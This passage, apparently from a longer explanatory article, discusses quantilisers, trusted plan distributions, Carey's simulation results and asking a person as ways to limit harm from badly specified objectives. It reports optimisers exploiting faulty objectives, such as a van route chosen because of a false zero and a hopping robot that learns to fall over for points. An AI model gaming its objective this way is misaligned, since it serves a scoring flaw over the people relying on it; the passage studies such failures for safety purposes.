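Unlike the other methods, a quantiliser can limit the damage from the false zero even if nobody suspected that entry. Suppose past drivers took D-A-B-C-D on 90 percent of days, D-A-C-B-D on 8 percent and D-B-A-C-D on 2 percent. The false zero puts D-A-C-B-D at the top of the ranking, so an ordinary optimiser picks it every day and the van drives 57. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 picks that tour on 16 percent of days, twice as often as the past drivers did, and D-A-B-C-D on the other 84 percent, so the van drives 46.9 on average, slightly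 more than the past drivers' 46.3. But if q were 0.08 or less, the quantiliser would pick D-A-C-B-D every day.

The trusted distribution has to be safe from the failures that the objective leaves out. *When to use quantilization* argues that teachers may forget to mention some failures, but should not omit mistakes they often make themselves. If the "trusted" plans came from software that used the same false zero, most of them might contain the bad tour, and the bound would be useless.

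The bound also applies to harm alone, without subtracting unrecorded benefits. Suppose half the rosters cause an unrecorded loss of $1,000 and the other half an unrecorded gain of $1,000. The net effect averages zero, but if the harmful rosters have the higher scores, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 picks only harmful ones. Carey shows that a quantiliser gives the best possible guarantee on net performance when the unrecorded benefits have a limit. If the benefits have no limit but the harms do, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee.

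Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty objectives. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, so an ordinary optimiser learned to fall over. Quantilisers beat the optimisers in all three tasks, but clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers had to learn the distribution from a limited number of demonstrations, which may explain the gap between the theory and the results.

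The risk can multiply over a series of choices. If an agent uses q = 0.1 separately for each of five choices, a harmful sequence can become up to 10⁵ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Drawing once from complete plans limits the factor to 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a suitable policy.

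### Asking a person

All four methods can discard good plans for being unusual. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar squares will also avoid "a giant pot of gold". MOReL forbids a short road if its networks' predictions about it disagree. A quantiliser never chooses a plan that is absent from the trusted distribution. If Boston had used a quantiliser that sampled only from hand-drawn bus routes, it would probably never have found the much cheaper ones that the computer found.

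An optimiser can keep some of these plans by asking a person. On the invented map, suppose the robot can ask Alice about the unfamiliar square before it sets out. It takes the detour if the square is harmful and the direct route otherwise, which gives an average of (−8 − 5 + 5) ÷ 3, or about −2.7 points. Always taking the detour gives −8, so the question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than about 5 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key to dealing with badly specified objectives.

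A quantiliser takes up no one's time when it runs, but it leaves the fault in place. If a dispatcher learns that the distance from A to C is 18 and corrects the entry, every later tour benefits. It is hard to know when to ask a person, though. A wide range or a disagreement between networks can prompt a question, but a false zero that looks like a measurement produces neither. A more general rule is to show a person any plan that scores much better than the trusted ones, instead of carrying it out or discarding it. The dispatcher would probably spot a drive of zero minutes at once, but could still miss a plausible wrong figure, such as a guessed overtime rate.
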